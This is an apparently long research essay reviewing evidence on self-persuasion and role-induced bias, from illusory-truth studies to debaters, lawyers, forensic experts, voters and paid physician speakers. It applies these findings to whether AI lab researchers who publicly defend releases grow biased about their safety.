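People also tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. This effect concerns how true people judge a statement to be, usually one supplied by someone else, whereas Downing and colleagues measured how extreme people's own opinions were. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues, in which people judged true and false statements, then judged them again two and four weeks later, mixed with new ones.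 People gave higher ratings to the repeated statements, whether or not they were true.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for publication bias, they found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). There was good reason to suspect such bias, because Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, had found that 96% of studies reported significant results.

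Judging a statement carefully at first seems to offer some protection against the effect of repetition. When people rated a statement's truth the first time they saw it, the effect was only 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero, although Ye and colleagues note that this protection seems to fade after about two days. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern for advertising claims in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*. Repetition makes these claims seem truer, but not when people focus on accuracy.

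People also differ in how much repetition sways them, and these differences are fairly stable. In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) found this in 108,600 judgements made in sessions spread over 33 days. According to EBSCO's *Illusory truth effect*, most of the increase in belief comes the second time someone encounters a statement, so the hundredth repetition of a talking point probably adds little.

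It is unclear whether anyone has tested the effect with speakers' own talking points. Ye and colleagues compared studies by many features, including the delay and whether people read or heard the statements, but not by whether participants had written or spoken the statements themselves. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process and that people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. A speaker's own lines should become easy for her to process, but she may have checked them when she wrote them, and she knows why they sound familiar.

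In a fairly simple test, experimenters could give speakers a set of equally plausible claims, have them use a random half in several interviews, and later ask them how true they think each claim is. They would also need listeners who heard the claims just as often, to separate the effect of speaking from that of exposure.

### Retelling events with a slant

The closest evidence comes from studies of memory. In *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories* (Tversky and Marsh, 2000), 75 Stanford students read a story about two new roommates, each of whom did as many sociable things as annoying ones. Some students then wrote a letter recommending one roommate to a fraternity or sorority, others wrote a complaint about one to the housing office, and the rest wrote down what they remembered about one roommate. Twenty minutes later, everyone tried to recall the whole story.

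Students who had written a slanted letter about one of the roommates tended to remember more details about that roommate that fit the letter. They also tended to misremember the other roommate's actions as that roommate's when those actions fit the letter. A researcher who often tells the story of a well-handled release might similarly remember it as including a safety test that her lab had run on a different model. But the students' ratings of the roommates' personalities did not follow the slant of the letters.

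The effect on memory was clearer when 62 students read about a murder with two suspects. Those who wrote a prosecutor's speech against one suspect later recalled more of the evidence against him and made more errors that incriminated him. Students who mentioned just as many incriminating facts in a neutral account did not show this bias, so rehearsing some facts more than others can't be the whole explanation. Tversky and Marsh think the slant gives people a framework that later guides what they remember.

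Telling a slanted story can also affect judgement. In *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events*, telling a story about a couple's conflict changed how people assigned blame two weeks later, even when the researchers neutralized differences in memory. In another study from the same paper, storytelling affected people's impressions of conflicts in their own relationships eight weeks later. Eight weeks is much longer than the experiments on repeated opinions lasted.

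People may not notice that they are slanting a story, or may not think it matters. Marsh and Tversky (2004), in *Spinning the stories of our lives*, asked people to record what they told others about their lives. The participants described 61% of their retellings as distorted, for example by exaggeration or omission, but only 42% as inaccurate. A researcher who leaves the awkward parts out of a story about a release might likewise consider her account accurate.

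### What to expect after years of sincere defence

A researcher who has sincerely defended her lab for years will most likely become surer of her view and slower to revise it. Her opinion may also become somewhat more extreme, but probably not by much, since even repeated statements moved ratings only a little in the experiments. Her opinion may also have been strong to begin with, which leaves less room for it to grow.

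The evidence for greater resistance is relevant but old and limited. Kiesler's participants came closest to her situation, because they endorsed something they believed and then faced an attack. The evidence that repetition increases confidence is newer, but it comes from judgements about colours. Downing and colleagues do not claim that the change in extremity lasts, and suspect that it fades. A regular guest might repeat her case hundreds of times, which could keep renewing the effect or could bore her, but no experiment here tested anything close to that much repetition.

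Years of public argument could also make a researcher less certain, if critics convince her that few others share her view or that her arguments are weak. Greater certainty can also be justified, since someone who has heard many objections and found good answers to them has some reason to be surer than she was.

Certainty and resistance to changing one's view would be easy to miss in a survey of risk estimates. A researcher who speaks in public and an equally well-informed colleague who doesn't might both put the risk at 10%. Their estimates might differ only after a serious incident, when the colleague raises his to 20% and the researcher who speaks in public raises hers to 12%.

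## Studies of debaters, negotiators, lawyers and expert witnesses

Most people in the experiments so far were students doing something unfamiliar. People who argue regularly might be harder to sway, because they know that someone else could have argued their side and that an opponent will argue the other. If practice protected against self-persuasion, an AI lab could avoid the problem by sending its most experienced speakers.

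Studies of debaters, negotiators, lawyers and expert witnesses usually measure role-induced bias, the tendency to judge in favour of the side one was assigned. Spamann (2020) points out in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that a gap between the judgements of two randomly assigned sides shows that at least one side is biased, but not whether both are.

### Debaters before and after a debate

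The cleanest evidence comes from debating tournaments, which assign debaters to sides at random. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments, two in person in 2019 and two online during the pandemic. The debaters averaged more than two years of experience. In each round, the organizers announced a motion, such as one regretting the EU's introduction of free movement, and the debaters had 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up.

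Before speaking, the debaters answered questions about facts that would help one side, such as whether more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought that the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also estimated how likely it was that teams arguing for the motion would win at least half of the debates in the other rooms. Leaving out the debater's own room made this a judgement about the strength of the case rather than personal skill. Finally, the debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

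The two sides differed by 7.2 percentage points in their beliefs about the facts and by 5.9 points in their confidence that the motion's supporters would win in other debates. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their donations before the debate did not clearly differ overall, but they did at the two in-person tournaments. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that online debaters hurried through the donation question, which came last and was the most complicated.

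The adjudicators at the online tournaments, who had no side to argue, answered the same factual questions, which gives a rough idea of how far each side moved. Their answers were 54.6% favourable to the motion on average, about 6 points below those of the debaters supporting it (60.5%) and about 3 points above those of the debaters opposing it (51.5%).

This smaller difference is the relevant one for an AI lab, where the natural comparison is between a spokesperson and a silent colleague. Half of the standardized gap is a *d* of about 0.13. If risk estimates in a lab had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that would be a shift of about 2 points, roughly half the shift suggested by the essay experiment in 39 laboratories.

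The results also varied a lot between topics. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was 0.83 standard deviations. On a motion about taking over empty homes during a housing shortage, debaters leaned slightly away from their own side, perhaps by chance. Nobody knows where in this range a question such as "was this release safe?" would fall.

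After an hour of debate, the gap in factual beliefs was 5.1 points. Schwardmann and colleagues measured confidence a second time only online, where the gap went from 6.9 to 7.9 points. Both changes from before the debate could be due to chance. The tournaments had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so the study could easily have missed a smaller narrowing. A small difference in donations had also appeared by the end of the debate.

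Political disagreement seems to have shrunk more. Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched the motion answered the factual questions 4.6 points more favourably to it than other debaters did. Afterwards, when many had just argued against their own politics, the difference was 1.4 points.

One-sided preparation explains part of the bias. Debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44% of the gap in confidence but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs. Biased scanning could explain more of the bias than these estimates, because a count of arguments is a crude measure of what someone thought about for 15 minutes.

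More experienced debaters were less biased about the facts. The two sides were about 4 points apart among debaters with more than the median number of years of debating, compared with 10 points among the rest. But the gap in confidence in the case was about 6 points in both groups. Experience also wasn't randomly assigned. Perhaps people learn to separate the facts from their speeches, or perhaps those who can't do this quit debating.

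Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. Schwardmann and colleagues asked the adjudicators to predict the debaters' answers, and the adjudicators expected a gap of 10.5 points on the facts, more than the actual 7.8 at those tournaments. The debaters belong to the same community and presumably know about the bias too.

The average effect was only about 21% as large as in earlier laboratory experiments, partly because the result for donations was weak. With the two measures of belief alone, it would still be only about 28% as large.

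### What the accuracy payment can show

Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for accurate answers from 5 to 50 euros, and the bias did not clearly shrink. This is only weak evidence that the bias was sincere, because under their scoring rule an insincere answer costs very little at either prize.

If a debater believes that a statement has probability *p* of being true and reports *r*, both written as fractions, her chance of winning the prize is, by her own lights,

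1 − *p*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *p*)*r*² = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on what she reports. Moving her answer 7 points away from what she believes lowers her chance of the prize by 0.07², or 0.0049. That costs her, on average, about 25 cents when the prize is 50 euros and 2.5 cents when it is 5 euros. Raising the prize tenfold therefore added only about 22 cents to the cost of giving an answer she didn't believe. These amounts are upper limits, because the researchers paid out only a random selection of each debater's answers.

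The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 to 5.0 points, which could be chance but could also mean that some debaters had not answered entirely truthfully when the prize was small.

Schwardmann and colleagues put the cost of the bias higher, at about 2 euros on the larger prize, by comparing the debaters' 65.3% chance of winning it with the adjudicators' 69.3%. But the adjudicators may know more. A 7-point shift unrelated to the truth would account for only about an eighth of the difference in their chances, unless some debaters shifted much further than the average. A debater who had sincerely persuaded herself wouldn't notice this cost. A bigger prize would give her a reason to think harder, but not to report anything other than what she now believed.

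Other results are better evidence of whether the debaters were sincere. Only 19% of them guessed anything close to the purpose of the research, and excluding them did not shrink the effects. When the debaters listed arguments, the share favouring their own side also fell, from 57.0% before the debates to 54.5% after. People determined never to admit weakness would probably not have conceded more to the other side.

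### Negotiators

The older bargaining experiments found larger effects. In 1992, Leigh Thompson and George Loewenstein had 40 people negotiate a fictitious wage as either union or management. The two sides' views of a fair wage differed by 0.78 standard deviations, and people remembered the facts of the case selectively.

In 1993, Loewenstein and three colleagues assigned 160 people to one side or the other of a fictitious trial and asked them what settlement would be fair and what the judge would award. The two sides' answers differed by about $17,700 on the fair settlement (a standardized effect of 1.09) and about $14,500 on the judge's award (0.83). The gap on the judge's award is more striking, because a negotiator who misjudges what the court will do may turn down a good offer. In experiments of this type, the bias arose after about half an hour and made settlements harder to reach.

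In 1995, Linda Babcock and her colleagues told some of their 94 participants which side they were on before they read the case materials, and told the others afterwards. When both negotiators in a pair knew beforehand, they were about $26,000 further apart on what was fair and $25,500 further apart on what the judge would decide. Much of the bias therefore seems to arise while people read the evidence. The advisers who saw a ball from an urn before or after learning about their commission showed a similar pattern.

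Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner published an exact replication of this experiment in 2019 and found effects about half as large. These effects are still larger than those in the debating tournaments, and they make the influence of timing hard to dismiss.

A negotiator in these experiments plays someone who wins or loses money, while a lawyer argues for someone else. An employee who owns shares in her employer and defends a release resembles both, so neither set of experiments matches her position exactly.

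### Law students and lawyers

Practising lawyers tend to overestimate their clients' chances, but this could be because they choose work that fits their existing views. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, point out that lawyers often choose their field, side, firm and clients. To avoid this problem, they surveyed students at four American law schools over two years, after moot court contests in which students argue an invented or past appeal. At three of the schools, sides were assigned effectively at random, as far as Eigen and Listokin knew. The students had typically worked on the case for more than 30 hours, and they overwhelmingly thought the law favoured the side they had been given.

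Their legal writing instructors rated the more overconfident students as worse advocates. At the debating tournaments, by contrast, debaters whose beliefs fitted their side got slightly higher marks, though that result was only marginally significant. Perhaps conviction helps in a speech, while a written brief improves when its author sees the other side's best points. Or weaker students may be worse at both writing and judging a case. If the first explanation is right, a researcher's belief in her company might make her a better podcast guest but a worse author of its risk assessments.

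Spamann tested whether the bias takes weeks of work to develop. In six semesters of a corporate law class, he had students argue an insider-trading case, *U.S. v. Newman*, as if before the Supreme Court. In each group of three, one student represented the government (the petitioner), one represented the defendant, and one played a justice. They usually had 15 to 30 minutes to read a short summary and ten minutes to argue. Then, in an anonymous survey, each student predicted who would win.

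Of the 391 students who took part, about 50% of the petitioner's lawyers predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with 20% of the respondent's lawyers and 40% of the justices. The 30-point difference between the two groups of lawyers has a margin of error of 11 points. A small change in a probability near 50% can reverse a prediction of who will win, so this difference isn't directly comparable with the 6-point gap in the debaters' confidence. If the students' underlying leanings followed a bell curve, the difference would correspond to a *d* of about 0.84, still more than three times the debaters' effect.

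Several differences could explain the larger effect. The students all argued the same case, and the debaters' results depended heavily on the topic. The students were also less experienced at arguing, made their predictions after speaking, and were not paid for accuracy. Spamann notes that a 30-point difference is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias at all, since a minority who change their minds completely can produce an average shift.

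In two of the semesters, half of the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as a "neutral, sober observer". The difference between the two sides was 26 points among those who read it and 31 points among in-class participants who did not. The first figure has a margin of error of 26 points, so the reminder could have had a useful effect, but there is no sign that it did. But in an earlier bargaining experiment, the bias disappeared when people wrote down the weaknesses of their own case.

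More time in the role did not clearly matter either. First-semester students learned their side five days ahead, before they had read any of the relevant law, and the difference among them was 29 points. They also read a much longer court opinion and had more time to argue, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that the bias grows steadily with each day of work on a case.

*The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reported ten experiments with 3,104 people in which having a reason to advocate was enough to change what people believed. In the first, participants read a story about Harrison, a finance chief on trial for embezzling $1.5 million, that stated whether he was guilty. They learned that they would defend or prosecute him in a game. Players would "disprove" evidence by pressing the space bar whenever his picture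 appeared, with $10 for the five best players on each side.

They also judged whether things he had done, such as returning extra change to a cashier or stealing a bike, reflected his true self. The defenders attributed 77% of his good deeds and 33% of his bad ones to his true self, while the prosecutors attributed just under half of the good ones and 69% of the bad ones. Pressing a space bar requires no argument, so the usual account of biased scanning doesn't easily explain this difference. But a person's "true self" is a vague idea, and people may have little to base their judgments on.

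The last two experiments used professional lawyers and more ordinary questions. The lawyers imagined representing either a chemical company or a former employee it accused of publishing trade secrets. In one experiment, they judged whether he had broken the law and how much of the $8.5 million claim he should pay. In the other, a correct answer about the theft entered them in a lottery for $200. The lawyers still leaned toward their imagined clients. The introduction to the lottery did not mention the odds of winning, so this incentive may have been as weak as the one at the debating tournaments.

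Melnikoff and Strohminger conclude that the bias is automatic and uncontrollable. In another experiment, they had warned participants that their role might bias them and told them to avoid this. Their evidence that people can become biased without arguing is weaker for the lawyers, because in the first of the two experiments the lawyers had to describe how they would help their client before giving their opinions, and some may have started building a case. Melnikoff's *Reporting Summary* (2020) records that the researchers excluded 16% of respondents for failing attention checks. Some of these checks came after people had learned their side, so the exclusions could have made the groups slightly unequal.

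### Expert witnesses

One side pays an expert witness, but the witness is supposed to be impartial, so in some ways the job is more like a lab researcher's than a lawyer's job is. In real trials, experts tend to reach conclusions that help the side that hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, give two possible reasons. Lawyers may choose experts who already agree with them, or experts may come to agree after being hired.

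Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, separated the two by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the experts attended a two-day workshop on assessing sex offenders and in return agreed to do paid work for a state agency. Weeks later, each met a real attorney who claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defence. Each expert then scored four case files, without knowing that all the others were given the same four.

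Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, with a *d* of up to 0.85. The effect was clearer on a psychopathy checklist, which requires more subjective judgement, than on a more standardized scale of the risk of reoffending. In a forensic psychologist's account, reposted as RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), the average difference on the checklist was about 3 points out of 40. On the standardized scale, only one of the four cases showed a significant difference. Scores from the two sides overlapped widely. In one case, prosecution experts' checklist scores ranged from about 12 to 35.

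By analogy, an employer should have less influence on an employee's estimate of the share of harmful requests a model refuses than on their judgment of whether the model's safeguards are "adequate". A lab that reports both might therefore publish accurate figures and a biased conclusion.

But the experiment doesn't isolate self-persuasion. The experts had not yet argued for either side when they scored the files. The attorney had made mildly partisan remarks to them and hinted at future work, so they may have been responding to his arguments or hoping to please him. Because the client receives the score, it may also differ from what the expert privately thinks. Murrie and Boccaccini report that experts knew about this kind of bias in general but often failed to see it in themselves. In Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie says that this was still true after the participants had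 seen how their scores compared. Experts in public jobs blamed those in private practice, and older experts blamed younger ones. Their answers suggest that most weren't knowingly shading their scores, although any who were might have been reluctant to admit it.

Later attempts to produce the bias have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe two teams that used the same materials, and only one team produced the bias. In their own online experiment, 159 people trained in assessing testimony judged a child's allegation of sexual abuse. On average, those hired by the victim's lawyer put the chance that it was credible at about 27%, those hired by the defence at 20%, and those hired by the court at 28%. The difference between the victim's side and the defence could be due to chance.

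The participants hired by the defence chose more evidence against the allegation than those hired by the victim's lawyer. They had also read a letter setting out the defence's view, so ordinary persuasion could explain some of the difference. *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, a summary from Palo Alto University, describes another experiment suggesting that experts may be more prone to this bias when the evidence has no blatant flaws. Evidence on whether a new AI model is safe is often ambiguous rather than blatantly flawed.

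Experts' existing views may also affect which side they work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whether they would take on death penalty cases. About 9% would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution, and this group was the most opposed to the death penalty. Another 20% would take no such cases, and nobody refused only the defence. These answers were hypothetical, but they show how hiring can add to role-induced bias, since an expert who already leans one way may take a job on that side and then lean further.

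### How these roles compare with a lab spokesperson's

| People | How they got their side | Time in the role before the judgement | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Openly by chance | 15 minutes, then an hour of debate | Present in the debate |
| Mock negotiators | By chance | About half an hour | Not yet met |
| Law students in class | By chance | Under an hour, or five days | Present for the argument |
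| Moot court students | Mostly by chance | Several weeks | Present at the contest |
| Lawyers with an imagined client | By chance | Minutes | None |
| Forensic experts | By chance, without knowing it | 15 minutes with an attorney, then the files | None |
| AI lab spokesperson | By joining the company and often by volunteering | Months or years | Sometimes a critical host or legislator |

The most important difference is that a spokesperson has usually chosen her side. She probably agreed with much of the company's case before she first defended it, which leaves less room for change and makes any change harder to detect. She may also have good reason to treat the company's decision as evidence, whereas a debater's randomly assigned side is no evidence about the merits of the motion. For example, she may reasonably think that colleagues approved a release because they had seen reassuring test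 results. If she becomes more favourable to the release for that reason, she is learning from her colleagues rather than being persuaded by her own defence of it.

Debaters also regularly have to argue positions they dislike, because sides are assigned at random. A spokesperson who has defended only one company for five years has never had to prepare the best case against it, which might make her more biased than a debater who has spent just as much time speaking in public.

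Facing an opponent seems to offer little protection against self-persuasion. The debaters' gap remained after an hour of opposing arguments, and the students in Spamann's class made their predictions after hearing the other side. Both sides were trying to win in these studies. A long conversation with a curious host might have a different effect, but none of these researchers tested one.

Fifteen minutes was enough to bias the debaters, and Melnikoff and Strohminger's participants needed even less time. But these results don't show that ten years in the role would produce a bias many times as large.

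### How long the bias lasts

The longest follow-up among the debaters was one day. At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues repeated their original factual questions after the preliminary rounds, by which time the debaters had argued about at least one other topic. The gap was still roughly 4 points, or 80% of what it had been just after the debates. Debaters who remembered their first answers had a reason to repeat them, which makes this a fairly demanding test. But the researchers could not contact anyone after the tournament, so what happened in the following weeks is unknown.

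Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner studied the question less directly. They had people without legal training sketch arguments for a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, and the participants' bias remained after the role ended. Spamann takes this as a sign that wanting to win isn't the whole explanation. Someone who has read the evidence one-sidedly may keep that reading when the motive is gone.

Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) followed clinicians and advanced students through a simulated case, from the first review of the evidence to testimony. Those on the prosecution's side rated the defendant as much more responsible than those on the defence's side did, and the difference did not fade, even among experts who wrote a joint report with an opponent. However, the researchers had matched people to sides by their existing attitudes, so the difference may have been there from the start.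 Also, only 48 of the 93 people who reviewed the evidence stayed until the testimony.

None of these studies tested whether the bias lasted for weeks or months after people gave up a randomly assigned role. This gap matters more for a former employee who advises a government about the company she used to defend than for current lab staff. Current staff rarely give up the role, and each new interview could renew the bias.

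## Field studies of voting, protest and paid promotional speaking

Researchers followed up the debaters' bias for only a day, but other studies have tracked voters, marchers and doctors for a year or more after they committed to a side. These people were acting in their own lives, with real consequences, but none of them did quite what a lab spokesperson does. Voters commit to a candidate but don't have to defend their choice, since the ballot is secret. Doctors who give talks for a drug company argue in public, but usually from the company's slides.

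### Voters just old enough and just too young

Comparing voters with non-voters can't show whether voting changes opinions, because people with strong opinions are more likely to vote. Washington and Mullainathan (2009), in *Sticking with Your Vote*, avoided this problem by using the voting-age cutoff. Americans who turn 18 just before a presidential election can vote in it, while those who turn 18 just after can't. Nobody chooses their birthday, so the two groups should be similar apart from the chance to vote and a small difference in age.

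If voting for a president makes people like him more, and voting against him makes them like him less, then supporters and opponents should be further apart among those who were old enough. Washington and Mullainathan looked for this two years after each election, using party affiliation as a stand-in for the secret vote. In simplified form, their model is

rating = *a* + *β* · old enough + *γ* · same party + *δ* · (old enough × same party),

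where "old enough" and "same party" are each 1 if true and 0 if not. Among people who were too young to vote, those from the president's party rate him *γ* points higher than others do. Among those who were old enough, the gap is *γ* + *δ*, so *δ* is the part that voting might have caused.

Opinions were two to three times as polarized among people who had been old enough to vote, an effect of 9.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect on opinions of senators was smaller.

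Only about 48% of eligible young people voted. If the whole difference came from those who voted, voting widened the gap by about 9.3 / 0.48 ≈ 19 points per voter. That seems too large an effect for voting alone. Some of it may be chance, and some may come from the campaign, since people who can vote have more reason to follow the news and argue with friends. The age cutoff makes it likely that eligibility caused the difference, but it doesn't make it likely that voting itself did.

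### Whether the effect lasts until the next election

In *Correcting Mistakes*, Elinder (2009) measured opinions in the weeks before the following election, when they could affect another vote. He mainly used Swedish surveys from 1979 to 2002. Between 79% and 89% of first-time eligible voters in Sweden turned out, so an effect of voting should have been easier to find there than in the United States.

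Elinder found no evidence that having been able to vote in the previous Swedish election polarized people's opinions of the prime minister's party. On a scale from 0 to 10, the party's supporters rated it 3.6 points higher than others did among people about to vote for the first time, and 3.5 points higher among those who could have voted in the previous election. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these two gaps runs from about −0.8 to 0.55, which excludes 0.93, the equivalent of the American result. But Elinder had no Swedish data from two years after an election, so he couldn't tell whether an effect had faded or had never existed.

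Elinder's American estimate is less conclusive. Just before the next election, the partisan gap was 20.9 points among those who had been too young to vote in the previous one and 22.8 among those who had been old enough. The confidence interval for the difference is about −5 to 9 points, so most of the original effect could have persisted. Elinder also tested 12 other opinions of the president. By a lenient standard, one moved in the predicted direction and one in the opposite direction, about what chance would produce. Washington and Mullainathan had also found no clear effect just before the next election, but considered their estimate too imprecise to be conclusive.

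Elinder offers two explanations for why an effect might be present after two years and absent after four. People may admit their mistakes to themselves when they are about to act on their opinions again, or the bias may wear off with time. The first would be better for an AI lab, because a researcher who had defended one release would see the next one more fairly as the decision approached. If the bias only wears off with time, each interview could renew it. But the first explanation may depend on the secret ballot, which lets voters switch parties without anyone knowing. A researcher who turns against a release has to do so in front of colleagues who heard her defend the last one.

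British data also suggest that the effects of a first vote fade. Jessen, Kuehnle and Wagner (2021), in *Downstream Effects of Voting on Turnout and Political Preferences*, compared people who turned 18 shortly before or after one of seven general elections. Those who had been old enough to vote were 3.7 percentage points more likely to support a party or feel close to one, but only until the next election. The gap in the share who could name a party they would vote for lasted longer. It was 5.2 points in the first election cycle and 3.4 in the second, and then disappeared. According to the researchers' later summary on the JOP Blog, the results were much the same for close, exciting elections as for dull ones.

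These outcomes concern whether people have a party at all, and only Elinder's study repeats the test of whether they come to like the party they chose. *Is Voting Transformative?* (Holbein, Rangel and colleagues, 2023) does not test this either. It combined a large survey of young Americans with a meta-analysis, and found that people induced to vote did not differ in their broader attitudes and behaviour from similar people who were not induced.

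Registering with a party is a more open form of commitment, and it had a clearer effect. *Party Affiliation, Partisanship, and Political Beliefs* (Gerber, Huber and Washington, 2010) describes an experiment before Connecticut's presidential primary in February 2008. The researchers wrote to a random sample of voters who leaned toward a party but had not registered with one, explaining that they had to register with a party to take part. In a later survey, people who had been sent the letter identified more strongly with their party, and their opinions of leading politicians had moved in line with it.

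The letter could have worked in other ways, such as by getting people to follow the primary. But J-PAL's *Understanding the Connection Between Party Affiliation, Partisanship, and Political Beliefs* concludes more broadly that being asked to declare a group identity may itself affect attitudes. A podcast host who introduces a guest as an OpenAI researcher asks her for something similar before she has made any arguments.

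### Students paid to attend a protest

Marching is more public than voting. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, studied 849 students at a Hong Kong university around the antiauthoritarian marches of 1 July 2017 and 2018. They offered a random group HK$350 (about 45 US dollars) to help estimate the size of the 2017 crowd, which meant going to the march. They made a similar offer to some of the other students to count metro passengers a week later, to separate the effect of marching from the effect of the money.

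The offer of payment raised attendance at the 2017 march by about 10.6 percentage points, from 1.2% in the comparison group. A year later, when no payment was offered, attendance was still 5.0 points higher. If attending the first march was the only reason for this difference, about 47% (5.0 / 10.6) of the students who went to the first march because of the payment went to the second because they had attended the first.

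The offer's effect on whether students marched again depended on how many of their classmates had also received it. It raised attendance in 2018 by about 8 percentage points where 75% of the surveyed students in the same subject and year had received it, but if anything lowered attendance where almost nobody else had. Students in groups where at least half had received the offer also reported more new or closer friendships with politically active people, so they may have returned because their friends were going.

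Bursztyn and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the students' political views had changed. In a draft from the year before, they had described beliefs and preferences as unaffected, but in the published article they say only that the estimates are noisy and that some change is possible.

The more cautious wording is right, because the experiment could hardly have detected a change of realistic size. Only about one student in ten who received the offer marched because of it. Suppose marching changed their preferences by 0.26 standard deviations, as much as the essays changed attitudes in the 39 laboratories. Average preferences in the whole group would then have moved by only

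0.106 × 0.26 ≈ 0.03 standard deviations.

The estimate for 2018 was 0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.17. Shortly after the 2017 march, students who had received the offer were 0.13 standard deviations more antiauthoritarian, a marginally significant difference. If the whole difference came from students who marched because of the offer, each of them would have moved by about 1.3 standard deviations, which is hard to believe.

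The experiment is good evidence that public acts can become persistent, but it provides almost no evidence about whether beliefs change as a result. Bursztyn and colleagues say most other research on protest treats participation as a single event. Such research can't show whether participation persists or whether beliefs change. Someone who has defended her lab for five years may likewise keep doing it because her friends there do, or because hosts keep inviting her, so a long record of interviews doesn't show that her conviction has grown.

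### Doctors paid to give talks for drug companies

Drug companies pay doctors to tell other doctors about their products, often over dinner. Of the groups in field studies, these speakers are the most like lab staff. They are experts who speak under their own names to people who trust them, and they then make decisions about what they have praised. An article in Healthy Skepticism's library cites estimates of more than 100,000 physician speakers in the United States, and describes the speaker as one of the main targets of a paid talk, if not the main one.

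Paid speakers tend to prescribe the drugs they speak about. WUOT (2013) reported that at least 17 of Medicare's top 20 prescribers of the drug Bystolic in 2010 had received money from its maker, Forest, for promotional talks. Together they earned $284,700 for speeches in 2012. But Forest had only recently begun to disclose its payments, so these figures can't show whether the talks or the prescriptions came first.

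Doctors often seem to have prescribed a drug before they were paid to speak about it. A drug company representative quoted by KevinMD (2010) said of a doctor, "If he didn't write [prescriptions], he wouldn't speak". A cardiologist whom Forest had paid $5,000 told KAZU (2013) that he was prescribing Bystolic before he spoke for the company. If companies choose speakers who already prescribe their drugs, speakers would prescribe more than other doctors even if giving talks never changed their minds.

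Tracking a doctor's prescriptions over time gives some evidence of whether paid talks change them, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Radio Free's *Doctors prescribe more of a drug if they receive money* (2019) describes an Indiana gastroenterologist whose Medicare patients had fewer than 60 claims a year for the drug Linzess from 2013 to 2015, and more than 110 in both 2016 and 2017. A maker of the drug paid him over $4,000 for talks in each of the later two years, up from $1,000 in 2013. The talks appear to have changed his practice, but the increase could also reflect the makers' much heavier promotion of the drug at the time. Their spending on doctors rose from under $4 million in 2015 to $10 million in 2016.

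Larger studies suggest that payments do have some effect. AARP reports on one in which economists linked company payments from 2013 to 2015 with Medicare claims and found that prescription spending rose by about 4% in the year after a single payment. They followed each doctor's prescribing of the same drug over time, so a lasting preference for the drug can't explain the rise. However, the payments included meals and travel as well as speaking fees.

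Even very small payments are associated with more prescribing. In a study of 46.2 million prescriptions described by The Pharmaceutical Journal, one extra payment, typically worth $13, was associated with 94 more days of treatment with the promoted blood thinners. A $13 payment is too small to be a speaking fee. If a meal and a sales pitch are enough to change prescribing, some of the increase among paid speakers probably has nothing to do with speaking. These figures are also only correlations, and sales representatives presumably visit the doctors and areas where they expect to sell most.

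Legal cases also wouldn't settle whether giving promotional talks changes what doctors believe about a drug. A Harvard Medical School news item cites legal experts who say that companies cross the line when they pay speaking fees in exchange for prescriptions. A doctor in such an arrangement has a reason to prescribe the drug whatever she thinks of it, so proof of the exchange would show only that the money affected her prescribing.

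The talks may also be a weak form of self-persuasion. *Tackling the excesses of pharmaceutical marketing and promotion* (2024) notes that speakers at these meetings nearly always use the company's own presentations. According to MM&M's *The rise and fall and rise of paid speaking*, speakers once had more freedom to mix and match slides. Since improvising seems to change speakers' opinions more than reading a prepared text does, a long podcast interview might affect a researcher more than these talks affect a doctor. The speaking fee may weaken the effect further if the insufficient justification account is right.

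### How closely these studies match a lab spokesperson's work

| Study | Public | Speaker makes an argument | Paid for the act | Repeated | Effect and how long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in the United States (Washington and Mullainathan; Elinder) | No | No | No | No | Partisan gap 9.3 points wider on a 100-point scale after two years; no clear effect by the next election |
| Voting in Sweden (Elinder) | No | No | No | No | None by the next election |
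| Voting in Britain (Jessen and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | 3.7 points more likely to feel close to a party; gone after the next election |
| Registering with a party (Gerber and colleagues) | Partly | No | No | No | Stronger partisanship in a later survey |
| Marching in Hong Kong (Bursztyn and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes, for counting the crowd | Sometimes | Attendance 5 points higher a year later; effect on beliefs unknown |
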